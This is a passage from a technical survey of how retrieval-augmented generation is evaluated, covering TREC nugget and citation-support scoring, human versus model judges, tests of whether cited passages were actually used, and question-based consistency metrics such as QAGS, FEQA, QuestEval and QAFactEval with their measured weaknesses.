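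Dietz recommends the same division of labour for a different reason: people who see a model's proposal first tend to accept it. In Dietz's prototype, an expert highlights text in system outputs or makes notes, and the model may only reword these as nuggets and match them. The TREC assessors spent about an hour editing each draft rather than simply approving it, but they still started from the model's selection of points. Dietz does not test whether the prototype's lists give better scores. Another weakness of model-written lists is that a competing system can predict them, as *Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out.

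GPT-4o was also stricter than the assessors. On the same edited nuggets, it found full support in 27% of cases, while the assessors found it in 36%. It chose partial support far more often (19% against 7%), and partial support earns no credit in the strict score.

### Longer requests at TREC 2025 and 2026

In 2024, the track used short queries from Bing search logs. The 2025 track replaced them with its 105 longer requests, such as the one about sports and society, but kept the limit of 400 words per answer. Systems therefore had to cover more material within the same limit.

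Upadhyay and colleagues added a second score for these requests. The organisers had already split each request into parts, and they now assigned each nugget to a part. A part counts as covered if the answer fully contains at least one of its nuggets. One answer to the sports request covered athletes' pay because it contained the nugget that pay is highly unequal and controversial. It did not cover the influence of business, because it only partially matched one nugget on that subject and missed another.

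Assessors scored 20 runs on 22 requests. The most complete run contained 39% of the vital nuggets and covered 70% of the parts of the requests, while the least complete contained 6% and covered 16%. The word limit may partly explain why even the most complete run covered most of the parts but left out most of the vital nuggets.

In 2025, automatic matching gave all 20 runs higher vital scores than the assessors did with the same edited nuggets, by between 0.03 and 0.16. The matching used GPT-4.1 and the requests were longer, so either the model or the task could have caused this reversal of the earlier result. A team that switches to a new judge model should rescore its old answers, because the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

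The 2026 track moved further towards research reports. It had 119 requests and allowed up to 1,024 words per answer and three citations per sentence (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026, *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*). People also compared answers in pairs. On one batch of 25 requests, Irankhah and colleagues' run scored 0.46 for vital nuggets under manual assessment and 0.08 under automatic assessment. This is one run, and the two assessments may have used different nuggets, but a gap that large would make either score hard to use alone.

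People do not always prefer the more complete answer. The paired comparisons included two runs from *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026). One used the open-weight model GLM-5 and averaged 754 words, and the other used GPT-5.6-Sol and averaged 937. The GLM-5 run did better when assessors judged answers as a whole, despite its lower nugget coverage, but the GPT-5.6-Sol run did better when assessors were guided by a list of nuggets. The two rounds used different requests, which could explain part of the change. Still, a list of nuggets directs attention to missing facts, and a reader without one may care more about clarity.

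### Checking a citation against its sentence

Nugget scoring ignores citations. To check those, an assessor reads a sentence of the answer beside the passage it cites and chooses one of three labels:

| Label | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | The passage supports everything in the sentence | 1 |
| Partial support | The passage supports some of the sentence | 0.5 |
| No support | The passage supports none of it | 0 |

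Citation precision is the total weight divided by the number of citations. Citation recall is the total weight divided by the number of sentences, so a sentence without a citation lowers recall but leaves precision unchanged.

Suppose the museum answer cites the passage on opening hours for its first sentence and the passage on prices for its second and third, and gives no citation for the station. The first sentence is only partly supported because the passage confirms the opening time but not the closing time. The total weight is 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5. Precision is 2.5/3 = 0.83, and recall is 2.5/4 = 0.63.

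The scale has no label for contradiction, so the sentence with the wrong closing time earns half a point. Citation scores have this weakness, as does any check that groups contradicted statements with unsupported ones.

Answers with several citations per sentence need another scoring rule. In 2024 and 2025, TREC's assessors checked only the first citation in each sentence to save time. When Irankhah and colleagues tested their system, they instead averaged the weights within each sentence. A model then deleted the citations it classified as unsupported, which raised precision from 0.73 to 0.93 and left recall at 0.73. Since they relied on a single model to assess support, some of that gain may be circular. In the answers they submitted, 24% of the sentences had no citation.

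Precision and recall also ignore sources that a system could have cited but did not. *DeepTRACE* (2025) accounts for these with "citation thoroughness", the fraction of all pairs of a statement and a supporting source that the answer cites. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate and there are ten such pairs, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10.

### Whether people or models judge support better

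Checking support by hand is slow, so TREC also tested a model as the judge. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o with human assessors on almost 11,000 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage, taken from 45 submissions across 36 topics. On 22 topics, the assessors worked without help. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own.

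GPT-4o and the assessor chose the same label in 56% of cases when the assessor worked alone and in 72% when the assessor saw the model's label. The higher figure is weak evidence that the model was right, because assessors may have followed its suggestion. Assessors working alone chose "no support" for 35% of pairs, while GPT-4o did so for 18%. The ranking of whole runs was again much more stable, with a tau above 0.79 for both precision and recall.

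An independent person judged 537 of the disagreements again to check which judgment was right. On topics where the assessors had worked alone, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of the sampled cases and with the first assessor in 31%. On the other topics, the figures were 52% and 37%.

Some of the assessors' mistakes came from careless reading. One passage said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated and that the romance was "perfectly age-appropriate", but the assessor found no support in it for a sentence that said the same. GPT-4o made other errors, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing, or judging that a passage partially supported a sentence when the two only shared a theme.

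The study by Thakur and colleagues suggests that GPT-4o was probably no worse than the human assessors, which is a narrower finding than their conclusion that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. Only one independent person judged the disagreements, and nobody rechecked the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed. If all the labels they agreed on were right, GPT-4o would have been correct in roughly 78% of the unaided cases and the assessors in 70%. Neither rate is high enough to settle whether a particular citation supports its claim. A second model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly than the independent person did, but that may only mean that language models judge in similar ways.

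### Good citations and complete answers

A system can have excellent citations and still leave out nearly all the important information. The table combines human scores from TREC 2025 for vital nuggets, based on 22 requests, and citation precision, based on 17.

| Run | Vital nuggets | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| uema2lab_base | 0.27 | 0.07 |
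| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.84 |

The most complete run had fairly poor citations, and the run with the best citations was the least complete. That run's name, "no-llm-refined", suggests that it copied sentences from the passages instead of having a language model write them. Copying makes it easy to support each sentence but doesn't make the answer complete. The third run in the table did badly on citations without being especially complete, so the trade-off is not fixed. Anyone who reports one of these scores should also report the other.

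Audits of newer models also find many citations that exist but do not fully support the text. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) asked three open-weight models biomedical research questions and checked 4,649 citations that led to real documents. Of these, 37% supported the claim, 47% supported it in part and 16% pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge model put the share of wrong papers at 11%. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which tested 14 models on research reports, found that more searching made the reports less accurate but hardly changed surface measures of their citations, such as whether the links worked.

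Conversely, sometimes the evidence exists but the sentence cites the wrong source. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found support for many claims in pages cited elsewhere in the same response, and for others in search results that the response never cited. A check that reads only the nearest citation would count all of these claims as failures.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

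A citation can support a sentence even if the model didn't use the source to write that sentence. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model may answer "Berlin" from parametric knowledge (what it learned in training) and then look for a passage to cite. If it cites a passage that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct even though the model didn't use the passage to answer. If it cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife, the model still didn't use the passage, and the citation is also incorrect.

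Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and causally affected it. Elsewhere in RAG evaluation, "faithfulness" usually means factual consistency.

Reading an answer doesn't show whether the model cited a passage for its content, so Wallat and colleagues changed the passages. They had Command R+, which Cohere trained for RAG, answer real search questions from five passages each. They then copied a short phrase that had a citation in the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and ran the question again. A model that cites passages for their content should ignore the added phrase. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time if it was a random passage, 57% if it was relevant but not cited before, and 55% if the model had cited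 it before for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment more carefully in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* and found lower rates. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and planted four consecutive words from the model's own answer in another passage. For example, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. When they planted the words in relevant but uncited passages, the model switched its citation for 14% of claims on the questions that Wallat and colleagues had used. The rates were 9% and 15% on two other question sets based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on web pages.

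Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cites the same passage without the planted words. This comparison matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation of these passages counts, the rate is 100% without the planted words, because the researchers chose passages that were already cited, and 79 to 90% with them. The high rate after planting is therefore not evidence that the planted words attract citations. Wallat and colleagues had no such comparison, so their 55% is hard to interpret. Their 57% is less affected by this problem, but the two studies used different models and counted differently, so it is unclear why that figure is so much higher than Khan and Bhuyan's 14%.

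The test is ambiguous in another way, because a model that cites the passage once the words are in it may be following, however clumsily, the instruction to use the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the cases by hand. The experiment shows that a few matching words can move a citation, but it does not prove that the original answer came from memory. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) reached a similar result by examining the internals of Llama 3.1 8B. They traced its decisions to cite largely to shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the passage and the answer.

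Training a model to find right answers does not seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents, including Search-R1, that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. None followed the planted words clearly less often than the original model, and one did so slightly more often on the web-page questions. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, but it could have missed smaller improvements. The agents also had to work from fixed passages, although they had been trained to search.

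Removing a source is another way to test whether the model used it. *ProvenAI* (2026) takes out one retrieved document at a time and checks whether the answer or its citations change. If the answer stays the same, however, the model may have drawn the fact from another passage or from its training.

Changing the fact itself is more informative. An evaluator could edit the museum's price from 12 euros to 14 and ask again. If the answer still gives 12 and cites the edited passage, the model is not taking the price from that passage, and it will keep telling visitors the old price after a real increase.

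## Checking consistency by asking questions

Question-based methods split the decision about whether a source supports a text into smaller ones. They turn the statements in the text into questions, answer each question once from the text and once from the source, and compare the answers. If the answers differ, or the source doesn't contain an answer, the text probably includes something the source does not support.

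Researchers developed these methods to check summaries against the news articles they summarize. In RAG, the retrieved passages replace the article, and the generator's answer replaces the summary. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) traces the idea to a 1999 evaluation, which assumed that a good summary should answer a reader's main questions about the article. In later versions, one person wrote the questions and another answered them from the summary. By 2019, programs could make fill-in-the-blank questions by deleting names from a text.

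In 2020, two teams separately built programs that wrote full questions about the summary. This turned the method into a consistency metric, an automatic way to score factual consistency. Their metrics were QAGS and FEQA, and two successors, QuestEval and QAFactEval, followed in 2021. All four run on language models with fewer than a billion parameters, far smaller than today's.

### How QAGS works

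Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, define the consistency of a summary Y with its source X as

E [ D( p(A | Q, X), p(A | Q, Y) ) ], with Q drawn from p(Q | Y)

Here p(Q | Y) is the probability of each question Q about the summary. The two terms inside the brackets are the probabilities of each answer A to that question, one given the source and the other given the summary. D measures how similar the two are, and E averages this similarity over all questions.

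Nobody can average over every possible question, so QAGS uses K likely questions and only the most probable answer to each:

QAGS = (1/K) × [F1(a₁, b₁) + F1(a₂, b₂) + … + F1(a_K, b_K)]

The a's are the answers from the source, the b's are the answers from the summary, and F1 is the same word-overlap score that evaluators use to compare an answer with a reference. The program works in five steps:

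1. It picks ten names and noun phrases from the summary. Each of them should be the answer to a question.
2. A language model called BART, which Wang and colleagues trained further on questions about CNN articles, writes ten questions for each phrase, or 100 in all.
3. The program removes duplicates, very short questions and questions that the answering model cannot answer from the summary. It keeps the 20 most probable of the rest.
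4. The answering model, a version of BERT, looks for a short answer to each question in the summary and again in the article. Its training data, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions without an answer, so it can also report that it found none.
5. The program calculates F1 for each pair of answers and averages the results.

For the museum answer, suppose the program keeps five questions:

| Question | From the generator's answer | From the passages | F1 |
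|---|---|---|---|
| When does the museum open on Sundays? | 10:00 | 10:00 | 1 |
| When does the museum close on Sundays? | 17:00 | 16:00 | 0 |
| How much do adults pay? | 12 euros | 12 euros | 1 |
| Who enters free? | Children under 12 | Children under 12 | 1 |
| What does the museum stand next to? | The central station | No answer | 0 |

The score is 3/5 = 0.60. The contradicted closing time and the unsupported station each lower the score by 0.2, so the total doesn't distinguish them. Comparing the pairs of answers does distinguish them, because the passages give a different closing time but no location.

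The score also depends on how the program divides the answer into questions. If it asked for the Sunday hours in one question, it would compare "10:00 to 17:00" with "10:00 to 16:00". Two of the three words match, so F1 would be 0.67, and the average would rise from 0.60 over five questions to 0.67 over four. A mistake by the answering model can also hide the error. The passage gives 17:00 as the usual closing time before it mentions Sundays. If the model gave that time for Sunday, it would match the incorrect answer exactly, and the average over the original five questions would be 0.80.

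Wang and colleagues give an example of partial credit. An article named the attacker in a London stabbing as Usman Khan, and the summary called him Faisal Khan. QAGS generated a question about his name and extracted both versions, but the shared surname was enough for an F1 of 0.5. The opposite problem occurred with an article on mummified birds. The question was where the birds were found, and QAGS extracted "ancient Egypt" from the summary and "six separate catacombs" from the article. Both answers were right, but they shared no words, so F1 was 0.

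A summary that copies the whole article gets a perfect QAGS score, and any system that only copies sentences will score nearly as high. QAGS therefore needs a separate measure of completeness, as citation precision does.

### The first test of QAGS

Wang and colleagues tested QAGS on two collections of news articles. In CNN/DailyMail, the reference summaries are editors' bullet points, and systems trained on them mostly copy and trim the article's sentences. XSum uses the first sentence of each BBC article as the summary and the rest as the source, and systems trained on it rephrase much more. The researchers used 235 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles by the Bottom-Up system and 239 summaries of XSum articles by BART.

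Three annotators read each summary beside its article and marked every summary sentence as consistent or not. The summary's human score was the share of its sentences that a majority marked consistent. XSum removes each article's opening sentence, which can contain facts that appear nowhere else, such as a person's first name. Annotators struggled to identify errors without it, so the researchers put it back for both the annotators and QAGS. Even so, the annotators agreed less on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail.

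The table shows how closely each metric's scores correlated with the human scores. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words, so it can match different words with similar meanings.

| Metric | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 0.545 | 0.175 |
| Best word-overlap metric | 0.297 | 0.132 |
| BERTScore | 0.276 | 0.025 |

On CNN/DailyMail, QAGS clearly did better than every other metric tested. It accounted for about 30% of the variation in human ratings (the square of the correlation), compared with 9% for the best word-overlap metric. On XSum, it accounted for only 3%, and with 239 summaries its small lead could easily be due to chance. QAGS therefore did worse on the dataset whose summaries are more like most RAG answers, which rephrase their sources.

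More questions improved the result, though not steadily:

| Questions per summary | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.416 | 0.156 |
| 10 | 0.412 | 0.155 |
| 20 | 0.545 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 0.579 | 0.177 |

Oddly, going from five questions to ten made no difference, while going from ten to 20 made a large one, so the exact size of the jump may not be the same for other summaries.

A better answering model did not help. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of BERT, which scored 76, 82 and 84 on the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Their correlations with human judgement on CNN/DailyMail were 0.552, 0.545 and 0.514 respectively, so the strongest model did slightly worse than the weakest. The quality of the question-writing model mattered somewhat more. The correlation fell to 0.479 with the weakest of three versions, to 0.515 when the model was trained on Wikipedia questions instead of news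 questions, and to 0.460 when the two answers had to match exactly.

Wang and colleagues took these results as evidence that QAGS is robust, but their own error analysis weakens that claim for XSum. They checked 400 XSum questions along with both answers. Of these questions, 8.75% made no sense, and in 8% of cases both answers were correct but F1 failed to match them. The answering model made mistakes on only 1.75% of the questions when it used the summary but on 32.5% when it used the article, so a low score often reflected an error in the metric. The SQuAD 2.0 scores were perhaps a poor guide to how well the three versions would answer questions about a whole news article.

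The researchers also compared QAGS with early entailment models, which classify whether one text supports another. The test used 373 pairs of summary sentences, and each metric had to rank the consistent sentence in a pair above the inconsistent one. QAGS ranked 72.1% of the pairs correctly and the best entailment-based method 70.0%, a difference of about eight pairs.

### FEQA and summaries that rephrase their source

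FEQA, which Durmus and colleagues introduced in the same year, masks a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence and turns the sentence into a question about the missing words. "Sally was born in 1958", with the year masked, becomes "When was Sally born?" The masked words are the summary's answer, so the answering model reads only the article, whereas in QAGS it reads both the article and the summary. As in QAGS, the score is the average F1 between the two sets of answers.

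In one example, a summary sentence named Dean Marney and Steven Reid as players who could return for a football match. FEQA masked "Dean Marney" and generated a question about who could return along with Reid. The answer from the article was Ross Wallace, which lowered the sentence's score. A word-overlap metric would barely penalize this error, because nearly all the other words in the sentence came from the article.

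Durmus and colleagues also studied how consistency varies with rephrasing. They collected sentences from several summarization systems, left out those copied straight from the article, and asked people whether the rest were consistent with it. To measure rephrasing, they counted the three-word sequences in each sentence that did not occur in the article. Two of the systems appear in both collections:

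| System and collection | New three-word sequences | Average share of annotators who judged a sentence consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, CNN/DailyMail | 13% | 70% |
| BERTSum, CNN/DailyMail | 39% | 95% |
| Pointer-generator, XSum | 97% | 40% |
| BERTSum, XSum | 98% | 61% |

The researchers describe this as a trade-off between rephrasing and consistency. The large difference between the collections fits that description, but within CNN/DailyMail, BERTSum rephrased more than the pointer-generator and was also consistent more often. Part of the gap could instead come from XSum's reference summaries, some of which contain facts missing from the article, such as the first name and party post of a politician whom the article calls only "Ms Wood". A system trained on such examples learns to add details. Unsupported statements were more common in the XSum outputs, while statements that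 contradicted the article were more common in the CNN/DailyMail outputs.

FEQA's scores correlated with human judgement at 0.320 on 748 sentences from CNN/DailyMail and at 0.263 on 286 from XSum. The best word-overlap metric reached 0.133 on CNN/DailyMail, and none had a positive correlation on XSum. An entailment model showed no significant correlation on either dataset. FEQA therefore seemed to work on XSum's heavily rephrased summaries, where the other metrics in the comparison did not.

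A larger test a year later did not confirm this. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) collected human judgements of 2,250 summaries from nine combinations of system and dataset. Some systems make far fewer errors than others, so a metric can appear to detect errors by giving higher scores to one system's style. After the researchers controlled for this effect, the correlation with human judgements was 0.00 for FEQA and 0.06 for QAGS, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-1, which only counts shared words.

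The correction probably explains much of FEQA's fall. Its original CNN/DailyMail sample mixed systems whose average consistency ranged from 64% to 95%, so FEQA could have achieved some correlation just by telling the systems apart. The correction cannot explain QAGS's fall, because Wang and colleagues had used only one system per collection. A more likely reason is the change in systems. Pagnoni and colleagues found that QAGS did better on CNN/DailyMail summaries from older systems without large-scale pre-training, such as Bottom-Up, than on those from newer systems, whose errors were harder for it to detect.

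### QuestEval and questions from the source

QAGS and FEQA generate questions only from the summary, so they cannot detect what it leaves out. An earlier metric, SummaQA, instead generated questions from the article and checked whether the summary contained the answers. In *QuestEval*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) combined both directions in one score and called the two halves precision and recall, by analogy with the retrieval measures.

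Precision uses questions from the summary S and answers them from the source document D:

Precision = (1/N) × Σ F1(answer from D, answer from S)

The sum runs over the N questions that the program generates from the summary. This is essentially the QAGS formula. Recall uses questions from the source and answers them from the summary:

Recall = Σ W(q) × (1 − u(q)) / Σ W(q)

Here u(q) is the answering model's estimated probability that the summary has no answer to question q, and W(q) is a weight for the question's importance. The final score combines P and R with the F1 formula, 2PR / (P + R).

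Recall checks only whether the summary answers the question, without comparing its answer to the article's. Scialom and colleagues chose this because F1 gives no credit for a right answer that is worded differently, such as "ACL" for "Association for Computational Linguistics". As a result, a wrong answer counts as much as a right one. In their example, an article describes a guard who slipped at Buckingham Palace. A summary that places the event at St James's Palace still answers the question of where it happened, so only precision can penalize the error.

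The weights come from a classifier that estimates how likely a human summary is to answer each question. To train it, the researchers generated questions from many articles and labelled each one important if the answering model could answer it from the human summary of the same article. A question about a bystander's age would usually get a low weight, and one about the place of the main event a high weight. The weights reflect what a particular newspaper's editors tend to include, so a museum's visitors or a contract lawyer would need different ones.

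The museum example shows why recall measures coverage. Suppose the program generates three questions from the passages: who founded the museum (weight 0.2), when it closes on Sundays (0.9) and how much adults pay (0.9). The generator's answer covers the last two, so its recall is 1.8/2.0 = 0.90, even though it gives the wrong closing time. With the precision of 0.60 from before, its QuestEval score is 0.72. If the answer were only "Adults pay 12 euros.", the passages would support all of it and its precision would be 1, but its recall would be 0.9/2.0 = 0.45. Its QuestEval score would be 0.62, lower than that of the first answer, which contains a contradicted statement and an unsupported one.

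The human judgements support the same conclusion. Scialom and colleagues used SummEval, a set of CNN/DailyMail summaries from 16 systems that experts had rated for consistency, relevance and two aspects of style. They also used the XSum summaries from the QAGS experiment.

| Version | Consistency, SummEval | Relevance, SummEval | Consistency, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.465 | 0.222 | 0.327 |
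| Recall only | 0.305 | 0.376 | 0.139 |
| Both, equal weights | 0.437 | 0.375 | 0.304 |
| Both, learned weights | 0.420 | 0.392 | 0.290 |

Precision alone matched the consistency ratings best on both sets, and adding recall weakened the match. The learned weights slightly improved the match with relevance but lowered the match with consistency. The combined score had the highest average match across the four ratings, so it is useful to someone who wants one number for overall quality. An evaluator checking consistency would do better to use precision alone, as Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) did for this reason in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*.

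Another comparison in the QuestEval experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers' own version of QAGS had a correlation of 0.204 with consistency on SummEval, less than half that of QuestEval's precision score, although both use nearly the same formula. The main differences were in the models that write and answer the questions. QuestEval used a newer language model, T5, for both tasks. Its answering model was also trained on questions paired with unrelated paragraphs, so that it would learn to recognize when a text doesn't contain the answer.

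### Which parts matter most

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, divided the method into selecting answers, writing questions, answering them and comparing the answers. They also varied the treatment of unanswerable questions. Starting from the best combination they had found, they replaced one component at a time and measured balanced accuracy at separating consistent summaries from inconsistent ones.

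| Change to the best version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change | 77.5% |
| Ask about named entities only, instead of noun phrases | 66.4% |
| Use the weakest question writer | 67.0% |
| Use the weakest answering model | 75.7% |
| Require identical answers | 68.4% |
| Compare answers by word-overlap F1 | 71.7% |
| Check only whether the source has an answer | 73.3% |
| Keep questions that the summary cannot answer | 73.8% |
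| Drop the penalty when the source has no answer | 72.1% |
| Make both of the last two changes | 67.4% |

These scores come from roughly 1,070 summaries, a fifth of the benchmark's validation data. Differences of a point or two could be chance, but several are much larger.

The choice of what to ask about made the biggest difference. A typical summary contained only three named entities (names of people, places and organizations, along with dates and amounts) that the program could use, so asking only about these would leave many statements unchecked. Noun phrases such as "the central station" or "a large knife" gave the program more than ten things to ask about.

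The best question-writing model was trained on pairs of statements and questions, the same kind of data that FEQA used. It mostly rearranged the words of the summary, and its questions were not the most fluent. They averaged about 17 words, compared with about 10 for the other models. The extra words help the answering model find the right part of the article. Given the clumsy question "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", the answering model found the right phrase, a footballer's call-up to the team. The more natural "What is Paul Merson not happy with?" led it to a different part of the article, and the statement scored 0.30 even though it was consistent. The weakest question-writing model reworded more and sometimes added things that were not in the summary.

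Replacing the answering model changed little, as in the QAGS experiment, but the replacements only supplied the wording of the answers. In every run, the same strong model, Electra-large, determined whether a question had an answer at all, and Fabbri and colleagues found that this step matters a great deal.

The program discards a question if the model cannot answer it from the summary, because such a question is probably malformed. If the model can answer it from the summary but the source has no answer, the question scores 0. Without this penalty, the program would take the model's best guess from the source, which might match the summary's answer by accident. Durmus and colleagues quote a summary stating that the world's oldest person died on March 5, 1898. The article gives that as her date of birth and does not mention when she died. A model forced to give a date of death could well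 return the only date in the article, and the error would get full marks. Removing both the filter and the penalty lowered performance by ten points.

The penalty sometimes lowers the score of a correct statement. One summary said that a band would perform two shows, and the article, about the group Twisted Sister, confirmed this. The model wrongly labeled the question of who would perform as unanswerable from the article, so the statement scored 0. If the model had been forced to guess, it would have named the group, and the statement would have scored 0.80.

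To compare answers, Fabbri and colleagues replaced word-overlap F1 with a model trained on 40,000 human judgements of whether two answers match. This raised balanced accuracy by nearly six points. Even checking only whether the source has an answer worked slightly better than F1, perhaps because F1 rejects so many correct paraphrases.

### Results on the SummaC benchmark

Fabbri and colleagues then tested the finished metric on the benchmark from *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), which combines six datasets of news summaries that people had checked for errors and converts all the labels to "consistent" or "inconsistent". The benchmark uses balanced accuracy because nearly all the summaries are consistent in some datasets and very few are in others. Each metric needs a cut-off score above which a summary counts as consistent, and this is chosen separately for each dataset using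 its validation data.

In the benchmark's original results, FEQA had a balanced accuracy of 58.7% and QuestEval 69.4%, while the best entailment-based metric reached 74.4%. Fabbri and colleagues changed the labels or the selection of summaries in two of the sets, so their figures differ slightly:

| Metric | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| QuestEval | 68.2% |
| Best entailment metric | 75.7% |
| QAFactEval | 77.8% |
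| QAFactEval combined with entailment, trained on artificial errors | 78.3% |
| QAFactEval combined with entailment, trained on human labels | 79.5% |

QAFactEval scores nearly ten points higher than QuestEval. Better components were the main reason the same formula moved from well behind the best entailment metric to two points ahead of it. That lead is less secure than the gain over QuestEval. QAFactEval was ahead on five of the six sets but almost six points behind on the other, and the published significance tests cover only the best combined version. On one set of XSum summaries, QAFactEval reached only 63.1%, not far above the 50% that a metric would get by passing every summary.

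The researchers combined the two methods by feeding the scores of all the questions and the entailment score into a very small neural network. Training it on summaries with artificial errors added half a point to QAFactEval's result, while training it on human labels from the same sets added 1.7 points. The version trained on human labels had a statistically significant lead over earlier metrics. Pooling the labels of all six sets did not help, which suggests that the best mixture depends on the kind of summary. A team with a new collection would have to label some of its own outputs to get the full gain, but it would need labels anyway to choose a cut-off.

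QAFactEval also did better than QAGS on the summaries from the original QAGS experiment. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.68 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.44 on XSum, compared with 0.545 and 0.175 for QAGS. But BARTScore, which doesn't use questions, reached 0.73 on CNN/DailyMail. It measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary, given the article.

Question-based metrics were also slow. On the same graphics processor, Laban and colleagues measured 34 documents per minute for FEQA and 23 for QuestEval, compared with more than 430 for their entailment metrics. They did not test QAFactEval, but it also has to generate and answer a series of questions for every summary.

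### Later comparisons

The next large comparison, *TRUE* (2022), used 11 sets of labelled texts and covered dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking as well as summaries. It reports the probability that a metric scores a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one, so random guessing would score 50%. The best entailment model averaged 81.5%. Q², a question-based metric first built for dialogue, averaged 80.7%, and QuestEval averaged 71.4%. Q² compares answers with an entailment model, which avoids the problem of matching words. Q² also ran on a model with 11 billion parameters, many times larger than those in the earlier metrics.

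Averaging the scores of Q² and two entailment metrics raised the result to 86.0%. This supports Fabbri and colleagues' finding that question-based and entailment-based methods make different mistakes, and here combining them required no training on human labels.

The comparison also showed a weakness of averaging scores over questions. One article reported that police had questioned a French presidential candidate and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The generated text instead said the claims were that she had worked illegally. Most of the questions about the text still got the same answer from the article, so Q² gave the text a high score. Using the lowest question score instead of the average would catch such errors, but then a single mistake by the answering model could give a consistent text a low score.

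Large language models can now do all the steps that once needed separately trained models. In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write questions about a summary and answer them from the source, and tested this metric on the QAGS summaries, among others. With a 32-billion-parameter model, Kendall's tau between the metric and the human scores was at most 0.31 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.20 on XSum, compared with 0.17 and 0.18 for QuestEval.

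That is an improvement on QuestEval, but Nguyen and colleagues did not include QAFactEval. More than four years earlier, Fabbri and colleagues had reported taus of 0.51 and 0.36 for QAFactEval on the same summaries. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, since Fabbri and colleagues measured a tau of 0.35 for QuestEval on CNN/DailyMail, while Nguyen and colleagues measured 0.17. Still, these results do not show that a much larger model beats a carefully assembled pipeline of small ones.

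## Where question-based checks fail, and versions built on language models

Question-based metrics did badly at locating errors in a text in the first systematic test of that ability, *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022). Researchers had already used these metrics to highlight wrong phrases and even to correct them. They assumed that because the metrics check a text with separate questions, a mismatched answer would show where the error was. For example, if the generator's answer and the museum's passages gave different closing times, the closing time was probably the error.

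### Locating the wrong words

For the test, Kamoi and colleagues used two collections of summaries in which people had marked individual wrong words. CLIFF contains summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles generated by BART and a similar model, PEGASUS. The other collection contains only BART summaries of XSum articles. QuestEval and QAFactEval labeled each name and noun phrase in 346 summaries as consistent with the article or not.

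The comparison included a simple baseline that checks the nouns, numbers, adjectives and pronouns in a summary and marks a word as wrong if it doesn't appear in the article. This baseline located errors better than both metrics on all three sets of summaries. On the XSum-only collection, the metrics were better than the baseline at judging whole summaries but still worse at finding the wrong phrases in them.

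The baseline is a weak standard of comparison because it cannot detect when a word from the source is used in the wrong role. For example, it would accept 17:00 as the museum's Sunday closing time because the passage mentions 17:00 for other days.

### Questions that inherit an error

Question-based metrics mark correct phrases as wrong mainly because they generate their questions from the text being checked. In one example, a summary correctly mentioned a collection of matchbox labels but added "for the past 15 years", which was not in the article. To check the phrase "matchbox labels", the metric would generate the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" Strictly speaking, the article has no answer to this, so the metric marks the phrase as wrong. A better answering model makes the problem worse, because it is more likely to detect that the question has no answer.

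For the inconsistent XSum summaries from CLIFF, 99% of QAFactEval's questions contained at least one wrong word, compared with 48% for QuestEval, whose questions are shorter. For CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 45% and 26%.

Errors in the question affected QAFactEval more on some datasets than on others. On CNN/DailyMail, it accepted 93% of the correct phrases when the question contained no error, but only 65% when the question included a detail missing from the article. On CLIFF's XSum summaries, the figures were 65% and 64%. On the XSum-only collection, QAFactEval accepted just 29% of the correct phrases even when the question contained no error, so inherited errors explain only part of the failure.

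Questions that inherit an error from the summary do little harm to the verdict on the whole summary, because they arise only when the summary contains an error. This is why QAFactEval's long questions could improve its overall verdicts while making it worse at locating errors.

### Long questions and short ones

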